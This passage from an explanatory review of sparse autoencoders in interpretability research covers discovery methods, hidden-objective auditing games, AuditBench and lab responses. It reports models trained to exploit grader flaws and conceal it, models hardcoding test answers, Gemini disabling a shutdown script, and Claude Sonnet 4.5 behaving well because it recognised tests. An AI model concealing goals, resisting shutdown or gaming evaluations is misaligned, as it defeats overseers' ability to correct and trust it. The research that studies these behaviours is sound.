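Most of the tests that SAEs lost began with a concept the researchers could already name. DeepMind wanted to detect harmful intent, Kantamneni and colleagues had 113 labeled questions, and AxBench supplied a list of 500 concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such tests miss what SAEs do best. They say SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts someone has already chosen but are powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The paper first appeared in June 2025, three months after DeepMind announced its decision, and was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

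A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline attracts clicks. Probing and steering start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas the goal of discovery is to find one.

### Why training might favor discovery

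A linear probe is trained on labeled examples, so all its weights go toward detecting one chosen property. An SAE is trained without labels to lower its loss on ordinary text, so a given concept may get its own latent, be spread across several, or have none. Peng and colleagues add that the SAE's version of an activation loses information, as DeepMind had found with unfamiliar prompts.

Probes are less suited to discovery than SAEs. Suppose a researcher wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. A probe trained on click rates might predict them well, but nobody could tell why from its hundreds or thousands of weights. The researcher could train separate probes for surprise, celebrities or politics, but only after thinking of those ideas. An SAE provides a ready-made list of candidate concepts, and a simple regression can pick out the ones that correlate with clicks.

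Errors also matter less in discovery. For example, the "living room" latent that missed the French phrase would still have been a good hint that living rooms mattered. A researcher can then use a language model to label the texts directly, without the latent, and the labels will show if the hint was wrong.

However, this check can't show what the SAE missed. If no latent represents an important concept, or if the latent that does has a misleading description, the concept never gets onto the list. That is a minor loss in a study of headlines but could be serious in a safety audit.

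### How well the distinction fits the evidence

Peng and colleagues sorted results that were already public into negative and positive. They counted as negative the probing and steering tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, along with the earlier work on unlearning. Their two main positive examples were a method for generating hypotheses from text, which the five of them had published in February 2025, and a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The couplet's first line ended in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs, which Peng and colleagues count as the same kind of tool.

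The way SAEs are trained makes the negative results understandable, but this explanation came after the results. Researchers at DeepMind already knew that SAEs train without labels and lose information, and they still predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

Sorting the studies by whether they compared SAEs with strong baselines would separate the positive and negative results almost as well. The negative studies made this comparison, while many of the positive ones did not. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed their explanation by intervening on the model, which tests whether the explanation is right but not whether a simpler method would have found it. Ferrando and colleagues got a positive result with a concept they had already labeled, but they did not compare their latents with a probe.

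Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have had some success with known concepts, including the better steering results of Arad and colleagues. They claim that SAEs have a comparative advantage in discovery, with exceptions. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) repeats the claim that most criticisms leave this advantage intact, but it cites Peng and colleagues for it, so the repetition shows their influence and isn't further evidence. Testing the distinction requires comparing SAEs with other discovery methods.

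### Generating hypotheses from labeled text

The method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did face such competition. It looks for features of a text that predict an outcome. The paper used pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–2007 US Congress labeled by the speaker's party.

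The researchers trained their SAEs on embeddings from an OpenAI model, which represents each whole text as 1,536 numbers, rather than on the inner layers of a chat model. They trained new SAEs for each collection, with between about 300 and 4,096 latents, and used a regression to choose the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome. GPT-4o then compared texts that activated a latent strongly with texts that activated it weakly, and described the difference, for example "asks a question directly to the reader".

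In the final test, which did not use the latents, GPT-4o mini judged whether each description applied to held-out texts. Another regression then tested which descriptions still predicted the outcome when all 20 were considered together. With 20 hypotheses, each needed a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to count as significant.

Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power a latent can lose when a description replaces it. Scale the outcome from 0 to 1, and let S be the difference in its average between texts with and without a feature. Then

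S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the description matches the latent. It is the smaller of two shares: how many of the texts that fit the description activate the latent, and how many of the texts that activate the latent fit the description. The number q is the smaller of the share of texts that don't fit the description and the share that don't activate the latent. If m and q are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11. The proof then guarantees a difference of at least 0.15 for the description of a latent whose difference is 0.26, but it guarantees nothing if the latent's difference is 0.10. All but one of the significant effects in the headline data were smaller than 0.2, so the test on new texts is more convincing than the proof.

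The researchers compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, then uses a language model to describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labeled examples to generate hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per collection. The number in parentheses in the table is a measure of how well all 20 together predicted the outcome, given as AUROC for headlines and speeches and as the share of variance explained for reviews.

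| Method | Headlines: significant | Reviews: significant | Speeches: significant | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | $11.02 |

The SAE method found almost twice as many significant hypotheses as the next-best method. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but some of the hypotheses it used, such as disappointment with the overall experience, restated the rating.

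Movva and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested how well each method could recover those topics. The SAE method scored 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two. On congressional bills, BERTopic nearly matched the SAE method, scoring 0.65 to its 0.67.

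The comparison was not entirely even. To limit costs, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, while the SAE method used 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the one that described the latents. The limit on texts did not affect the headlines, though, where the SAE method had its largest lead. A bigger concern is that current language models can read far more text than those used in the comparison. Movva and colleagues argued that a language model could consider only a few examples at a time, which was a fair point in 2024, but the result may not hold against a baseline built with a current model.

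Some of the findings were new. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from the SAE method raised this to 0.74. But not every predictive feature reflected a deep difference between the parties. The strongest predictor of a Republican speaker in the list of 20 was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled Congress and handled much of its routine business.

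The headline data fit Peng and colleagues' argument particularly well. A predictor that used all the SAE's latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one that used the original embeddings. The SAE was worse for prediction, as in the probing studies, but still led to the best list of reasons.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, later applied the idea to chat models. It used latents to generate hypotheses about how responses differ between models, such as in whether they ask the user for more context.

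### The auditing game

Discovery is harder for safety researchers, because a model may have been trained to hide what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal involved reward models, automated graders that score a chat model's answers during training. The model had learned about supposed flaws in these graders, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, and it exploited those flaws and concealed that it was doing so.

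*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Its summary does not give results by each team's level of access, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the successful teams needed SAEs. Even a perfect split between teams with and without SAEs would be weak evidence, because there were only four teams and they also differed in skill and luck.

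*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, provides better evidence. It reports that Marks and colleagues could also get clues without an SAE. When they made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the graders' flaws. When the model continued a text that discussed "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. SAEs were therefore probably not necessary for finding this goal, though they may have made it easier. The SAE in the original audit also had an unusual advantage, since its training data included the invented documents that had taught the model about the flaws.

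Sheshadri and colleagues taught their own model 52 flaws through similar documents, trained it to exploit most of them, and then trained it to hide this. The model also exploited five flaws left out of the exploitation training, so it seemed to have learned a general goal and not just a set of habits. The two sampling tricks almost never worked on it.

They then tried a standard SAE, which the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies, one also fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, for instance when it added a country's population or a needless decimal point. However, the researchers already knew what to look for when they found this latent. In the original Llama, it fired mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor would have learned very little from its usual description. The researchers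 did not run a new game and were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

### A larger test of hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* is the closest thing so far to a fair test of SAEs for this kind of discovery. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search many times without learning the answer from earlier attempts. The benchmark has 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. It combines two ways of teaching each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gives 56 models.

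The agent, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it found the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, none of which looked inside the model, used a second language model to write many varied prompts and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The SAE tool, which listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts, helped little with any type of model.

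SAEs helped considerably with one behavior, a bias against regulating AI. On one version of the model with this bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose latents pointed it toward AI policy. But two of the prompting tools led to 15 successes each, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, led to 14.

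Another case suggests that the agent was partly to blame. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool provided a useful clue by listing a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have followed up on the clue.

The test was also hard for the SAE tool, because general prompts may not trigger a behavior that appears only in discussions of, say, a particular law, and the tool did not compare the model's latents with those of the original Llama. Even so, SAEs barely helped in a search for unknown concepts when compared with strong baselines. This counts against the broader claim that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery, but it does not undermine their success with text collections.

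### Finding what training changed

Two studies from 2026 used SAEs to compare a model before and after further training. Separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 in one doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by training one SAE on activations from the original model and all its later versions, then measuring how much each latent's average strength changed.

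They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, as it learned to solve math problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Only about ten latents changed much. The ones that grew stronger fired on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, while the ones that weakened fired on things like the objects and units in a problem. The model seemed to have mostly learned how to lay out an answer.

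To check this, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the result about layout applies mainly to short training.

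The SAE was useful for showing which parts of the layout had changed, but scoring the answers with and without the format requirement would have revealed the main finding. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. A stronger baseline would be the difference between the average activations of the trained and original models, which gives a steering direction without an SAE.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to study the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained four copies of the model on logic, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools, then ran activations from before and after training through the same SAEs. After training on logic, layer 22 activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, but the similarity between their latents had fallen to 0.56.

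A threshold can make a small change look much bigger, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the SAE uncovered a large hidden change. In the earlier worked example, the first two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and thresholds of 2 and 1.5. If an activation moves from (3, 1.4) to (3, 1.6), its similarity to the original is 0.999. But the second latent switches on, so the latents change from (3, 0) to (3, 1.6), with a similarity of only 0.88.

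Some of Chopra's more specific findings rest on very few latents. The paper reports that 40% of the latents that training on logic disrupted at layer 22 concerned computer code, although the task involved no programming. That was four latents out of ten, because the method looked up only the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change. The paper also concludes that training on refusals mostly affects early layers, because it disrupted 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Those totals differ because the method found three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The findings are interesting leads to check on other models, and DeepMind's free SAEs allowed an independent researcher to produce them.

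### Simpler methods and a fair comparison

People can also discover unexpected things without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used a linear probe to find data flaws like the one DeepMind's question-mark latent had exposed. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training leaves readable traces in the plain difference between a model's activations before and after the training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a language model agent given these differences identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than baselines that used only prompts. A February 2026 paper by Elias Kempf and colleagues concluded that simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing, which means finding the differences between two models.

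This leaves a narrower argument for SAEs, that they produce a long and varied list of candidates at low cost. A fair test would need known answers hidden from both the methods and the people who tune them, so that researchers could count what each method missed as well as what it found. Every method should get the same data, budget and language model. The comparison should include a strong language model that reads the texts directly, and a partly random SAE of the kind Korznikov and colleagues built, which would show how many good leads arise by chance.

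The test should also count false leads against each method. In *AuditBench*, a tool that steered models toward honesty made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it investigated these false confessions. An SAE that lists many plausible but irrelevant latents could mislead an agent in the same way. Some of the behaviors in the test should arise from ordinary training, because the traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest that implanted behaviors may be unusually easy to detect.

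## How researchers and other laboratories responded to the decision

### Whether DeepMind ran the right test

The first objections to DeepMind's March 2025 report concerned the experiment. Tom McGrath, of Goodfire, wrote on X that methods like SAEs were exciting because they learn without labels, which McGrath considered the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent each concept cleanly, and break activations down completely. Finding unexpected concepts still looked promising. DeepMind had tested the other two hopes, and Nanda thought a clean and complete breakdown should have produced better probes.

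Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE fully broke every activation into understandable latents, a probe on a few of them might generalize no better than a dense probe. In Marks's view, DeepMind had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so the result was evidence more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs.

In DeepMind's experiment, an algorithm chose the latents, and nobody used their meanings. Marks also described a fairer test, in which a person would choose which latents to keep based on what they stood for. Marks and colleagues had already taken this approach with a method called SHIFT, on the biographies task that SAEBench later adapted. A person looked through the latents behind a classifier's decisions and switched off those that concerned gender. This required no labeled data that separated gender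 from profession.

Marks thought that most of interpretability's value lay in problems like this, where the available data can't separate good behavior from bad. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what it thinks they believe. When the two agree, its answers are the same either way, so those examples can't show which it is doing. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

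SHIFT is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks agreed that this made the task easier than expected, but did not accept that it undermined the general argument. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to judge which latents were relevant, and gained little. A careful person might do better, but DeepMind's report did not include that test.

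Nanda's main answer was that people want to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Another member of the team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. These are useful for a first look, the team member argued, but they leave odd gaps and draw boundaries in strange places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably work better. Marks mostly agreed, and had already been treating SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about which problems interpretability should try to solve than about SAEs.

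### The case that the field overcorrected

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso objected that researchers who had been excited about SAEs in 2024 were now saying that they didn't work and implying that nobody should study them. Garriga-Alonso had no successful SAE project to defend, having worked on networks small enough to analyze by hand. Garriga-Alonso argued that understanding how a model thinks requires finding its concepts, and that SAEs are the best attempt at this so far. Although many latents make no sense, a good portion of them do.

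Garriga-Alonso acknowledged that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, but said that a researcher tracing a behavior can work around this by treating the reconstruction error as one more part of the circuit. If the error has little effect on the behavior, the latents explain the behavior fairly completely. If the error has a large effect, the researcher knows that something important is missing. An SAE with a mediocre overall score can therefore still explain particular behaviors well.

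This is a good reply to complaints about reconstruction error, but it doesn't address every fault. Feature absorption, for example, can occur even when the error term e is zero. And in DeepMind's test on unfamiliar prompts, knowing that e contained useful information would not have made the latents better at detecting harm.

The rest of the case depends on SAEs improving. Garriga-Alonso suggested using earlier tokens to help decide which latents should fire, and using reinforcement learning to choose them. It was also possible that concepts are not directions at all, in which case SAEs might start working once researchers had a better theory. These were only proposals, and the record of improvement is mixed. The Matryoshka design reduced absorption, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant progress in probing across eight designs. In 2026, Garriga-Alonso and David Chanin published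 a benchmark that tests SAEs on realistic artificial data.

### Critics who had expected SAEs to fail

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the mistake long predated SAEs. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cited DeepMind's decision as the latest evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The newsletter version of their essay opened by saying that DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability, although the team had deprioritized only SAEs. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers to SAEs.

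They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, and they reasoned that if a paragraph could explain its behavior, a much smaller model could do the same job. They concluded that a short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The essay also listed earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2023, DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model performed one task, and the parts it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommended moving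 resources elsewhere.

The comparison with saliency maps was apt, since Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with the usual scores for SAE latents. The compression argument is a strong objection to the hope of explaining an entire model, but a weaker one to explaining one behavior at a time, because a developer who wants to know why a model mixed Chinese into an English answer doesn't need to explain everything else it can do.

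Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop. It starts with a high-level property such as honesty and looks for the corresponding pattern across many neurons. This is closer to SAEs than the essay suggests, because an SAE latent is also a pattern across many neurons. The main difference is that in representation engineering the researcher chooses the property first.

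In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of the essay, the original poster saw no reason the two approaches could not coexist. One participant had lost interest in work that applied SAEs to yet another model without a baseline, but still wanted research that fixed known faults or compared SAEs with strong alternatives. The same participant pointed out a weakness in an Anthropic demonstration in which researchers made a model answer a question about Texas as if it were about China. They had multiplied the strengths of the China latents by 8 and those of the Texas latents by −2. If the latents had separated the two places cleanly, setting the Texas ones to zero should have been enough.

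Hendrycks returned to the subject in December 2025, in a comment thanking Nanda for publicly changing course. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly around Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, so this was not just hindsight. However, a general prediction that interpretability would disappoint doesn't explain why SAEs did badly on some tasks and better on others.

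### Potts on how to test an explanation

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AxBench, agreed that the field had followed a few influential people. In August 2024, days after the first Gemma Scope release, Potts wrote that researchers were converging on SAEs too early, because SAEs had no record of success that justified ignoring the alternatives. Potts thought the later reaction was just as irrational, because negative results from outsiders had little effect until insiders began to express doubts, and then opinion turned abruptly.

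Potts set out these views in notes to a comic rap about SAEs and their rivals, posted in June 2026. Potts argued that even an SAE with no reconstruction error might have the wrong latents, because different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations, as in feature absorption.

Potts favors tests that intervene on the model. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and a researcher thinks that one part of its activations stores the sum in the parentheses. The researcher runs the model on 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 and copies that part into the first calculation. If the explanation is right, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6. The evidence is much stronger if this works on many new problems, because a large network, even a random one, contains so much structure that a flexible method can match almost anything in the examples it was fitted to.

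Potts also wanted shared benchmarks. Olah and Adam Jermyn had argued that interpretability researchers were still working out the field's basic questions and needed room to explore without fixed measures. Potts had some sympathy with this but thought that working without benchmarks favored famous groups, whose ideas get attention anyway, while a benchmark lets an unknown group show that its method works. AxBench had taken a few months and very little money to build, so Anthropic could easily afford to make many similar benchmarks.

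Finally, Potts doubted that SAEs allow truly open exploration. A researcher fixes the number of latents in advance, and if a concept doesn't appear, they can only use SAEs to check whether the model lacks it by training another SAE. Potts estimated that retraining Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing, not counting the cost of producing and storing the activations.

Potts has a stake in the dispute because he is a developer of a rival method, which searches for directions by making swaps like the one in the arithmetic example. But the second verse of the rap criticizes that method too. The method needs carefully matched pairs of examples, and searching every part of a model for the best swap can turn up meaningless patterns.

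### DeepMind's pragmatic program

In December 2025, DeepMind's team drew general advice from its experience with SAEs and called it a pragmatic vision for interpretability. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and use whatever methods worked.

A project should start with what the team called a North Star, such as making sure that future models don't behave well only because they think someone is testing them. Researchers can't study future models, so they need a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers of progress toward that goal, and reconstruction error did not meet this standard. A proxy can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly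 on a benchmark but miss real deception if it responds only when a model writes "I should lie now".

The team also advised trying the simplest methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When told that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so the team never needed to examine its activations. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

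SAEs were the main case study. The team said it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress with sparsity and reconstruction instead of proxy tasks. In a talk the day after the advice appeared, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but said they did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. This is close to the position of Peng and colleagues, and the evidence for it has the same gaps. The team also now valued Ferrando and colleagues' study of known and unknown names more as evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool than for its findings on hallucination.

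The team urged other researchers to begin their next project by naming a North Star and a proxy task, and to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. It thought this advice also applied outside large companies, partly because simple methods need less computing. It still welcomed SAE research on problems such as exposing a model's hidden goals, but warned that many people were already working on this. It thought researchers could have far more impact by studying models that reason in writing.

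### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example came from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests therefore no longer showed how it would behave when it thought a situation was real.

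Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering. As Nanda described it, the researchers took activations from prompts such as "you're in a test" and subtracted activations from prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the resulting direction v from the model's activations during the safety tests:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

x′ = x − αv

Here a is the activation on each kind of prompt, and α sets the strength of the change. When the model was less aware that it was being tested, its rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

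DeepMind reported that SAEs did no better than this simple direction. The result surprised the team, which would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer an abstract concept like awareness of being tested. The finding agrees with AxBench, though later work got better steering from well-chosen SAE latents.

The 8% figure is an imprecise measure of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The steering reduced the model's awareness of tests but did not remove it, and DeepMind considered current alignment tests contrived. Subtracting the direction could also have caused some of the bad behavior, if the direction contained something related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doubted this had happened but warned others to check for it. Still, a method that takes a few lines of arithmetic showed that a score of 0% had been misleading.

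### Planning and basic science

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the program chose projects. Ngo argued that asking in advance how research will be useful, and where a team has a comparative advantage, steers people away from important discoveries, which scientists often make out of open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo also worried that safety researchers were settling for modest reductions in risk and had stopped trying to understand intelligence.

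DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs and thought some of the field should continue with it. The team said its members disagreed about how much to do, but it expected researchers to do too much because they enjoy it. As a compromise, the team let people follow their curiosity for a limited period, often two weeks, before looking for a task that could show whether they had found anything real. They could choose to continue, and projects such as designing a new kind of network could take longer.

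The Sonnet example supports Ngo to some extent, because DeepMind held it up as a model even though the team behind it was less strict about proxy tasks than DeepMind advised others to be. DeepMind reported that Lindsey found measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful during the research. His team often started with a strange behavior and tried many methods until it understood what was going on. DeepMind considered the team unusually successful, but doubted that most readers could safely work the same way.

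Potts was also concerned about patience, since researchers had spent only about four years trying to reverse-engineer large language models and the job, Potts thought, might take 40 years, or even 400. If advanced AI arrives much sooner, as DeepMind's team thought plausible, a program that needs decades will not help to make it safe. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and experiments on SAEs cannot settle that question.

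### Anthropic's work after March 2025

Anthropic, unlike DeepMind, did not reduce its work on this family of methods. On March 27, 2025, the day after DeepMind's report, Anthropic published the study in which a model planned a rhyme. The study used cross-layer transcoders, which read the activation at one layer and help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another across the model.

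Potts took this as a sign that Anthropic had left SAEs behind, but the company continued to use them. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" in *Circuits Updates*. They wrote that Anthropic's researchers usually find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, look at which latents were active, and then use those latents to monitor other conversations or trace the cause. For the published safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, they had compared contrasting prompts to find the relevant groups of latents.

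The same update describes a practical problem with SAEs, which produce a separate set of latents for every token, many of them concerning grammar or particular words. If 100 latents are active on each token, a researcher has 50,000 latent activations to read for a 500-token reply. Der and colleagues instead averaged the model's activations across a whole message and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves only 100 latent activations to read per message.

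They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of SAE. Using the new SAE's latents, it picked out the right message from ten candidates 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE, whose latents often revealed specific words. But when asked which latents described a message more completely, it preferred the new ones 77% of the time. The new SAE therefore loses detail but gives a better summary. These figures don't show whether either SAE is better than asking a language model to read the conversation and summarize it.

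Other Anthropic researchers kept studying individual latents. In *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) examined how a model represents the same visual content in different formats, including pictures made of text characters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Arad and colleagues had already addressed the same problem with their output score.

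Anthropic also developed newer methods. In May 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and added more SAEs in the same release. A July 2026 paper listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. By 2026, SAEs were one tool among several at Anthropic, much as DeepMind had recommended, but Anthropic was still trying to improve them.

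### New suites from Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team made the largest new commitment to SAEs in 2026 outside Google. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Six are base models and one is a chat model, and the largest has about 35 billion parameters. The SAEs all read the residual stream and use the TopK design, with 50 or 100 latents active on each token. The Qwen team argued that SAEs could help developers improve models as well as study them, and tried several uses.

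| Use | What the Qwen team did | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | Flagged a text if any of a few chosen latents fired | F1 above 0.90 in English | No trained probe |
| Choosing safety training data | Wrote examples to activate safety latents that the existing data missed | 77.75% accuracy | 71.75% with the same amount of ordinary safety data |
| Preventing unwanted switches into Chinese | Penalized Chinese-language latents during fine-tuning | Switches in 0.22% of answers | 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53% with the best other method |
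| Preventing endless repetition | Used latents to make the model repeat itself, then trained it to avoid doing so | Repetition fell faster and further | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The toxicity result shows that latents can make a good detector with few labels, since a tenth of the data gave about 99% of the performance. But the team did not train a linear probe on the same examples, so the result does not resolve the main criticism of SAEs.

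The accuracy score also makes the safety result look more impressive than it is. The score averages how often the model resists harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Compared with the same amount of ordinary safety data, the new examples cut wrongful refusals from 34.5% to 20.5%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. The gain therefore came entirely from fewer wrongful refusals, which is useful but did not make the model harder to misuse.

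The work on language switching is better evidence for SAEs, because it included competing methods and concerned a concept the team already knew. During fine-tuning, the team added a penalty whenever a Chinese-language latent's raw score s rose above its usual average m for text in the language the model was supposed to use:

penalty = max(0, s − m)

This worked much better than the alternatives in the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the table. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage was small, with switches in 0.66% of answers compared with 0.70% for the next-best methods. The comparison did not include a direction computed from the difference between Chinese and other text, which might have worked as well.

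To reduce repetition, the team first hoped to steer the model into producing better answers for training, but steering could not produce correct reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Bad examples were easier to make, and their fluency didn't matter because the model was learning to avoid them. The latents also helped the team avoid a mistake, because the ones that fired during endless repetition also fired when a user asked the model to repeat something. Suppressing them directly could have damaged the model's ability to repeat things on request.

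In June 2026, a separate Alibaba group, He, Wang and colleagues, described another suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and adopted the JumpReLU design largely because of its results in Gemma Scope. The suite covered both sublayers and the residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models, but only some early layers of the third. The group used a public text dataset and 14 graphics processors, and promised to release the weights in the following months.

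Their demonstration shows why steering should be evaluated with more than one measure. Strengthening a refusal latent in the 4-billion-parameter model raised its refusals of unsafe prompts in one test from 68.5% to 95%, but also raised its refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The group compared the latent with a random one but not with a refusal direction computed without an SAE, even though it cited earlier work that had found such a direction.

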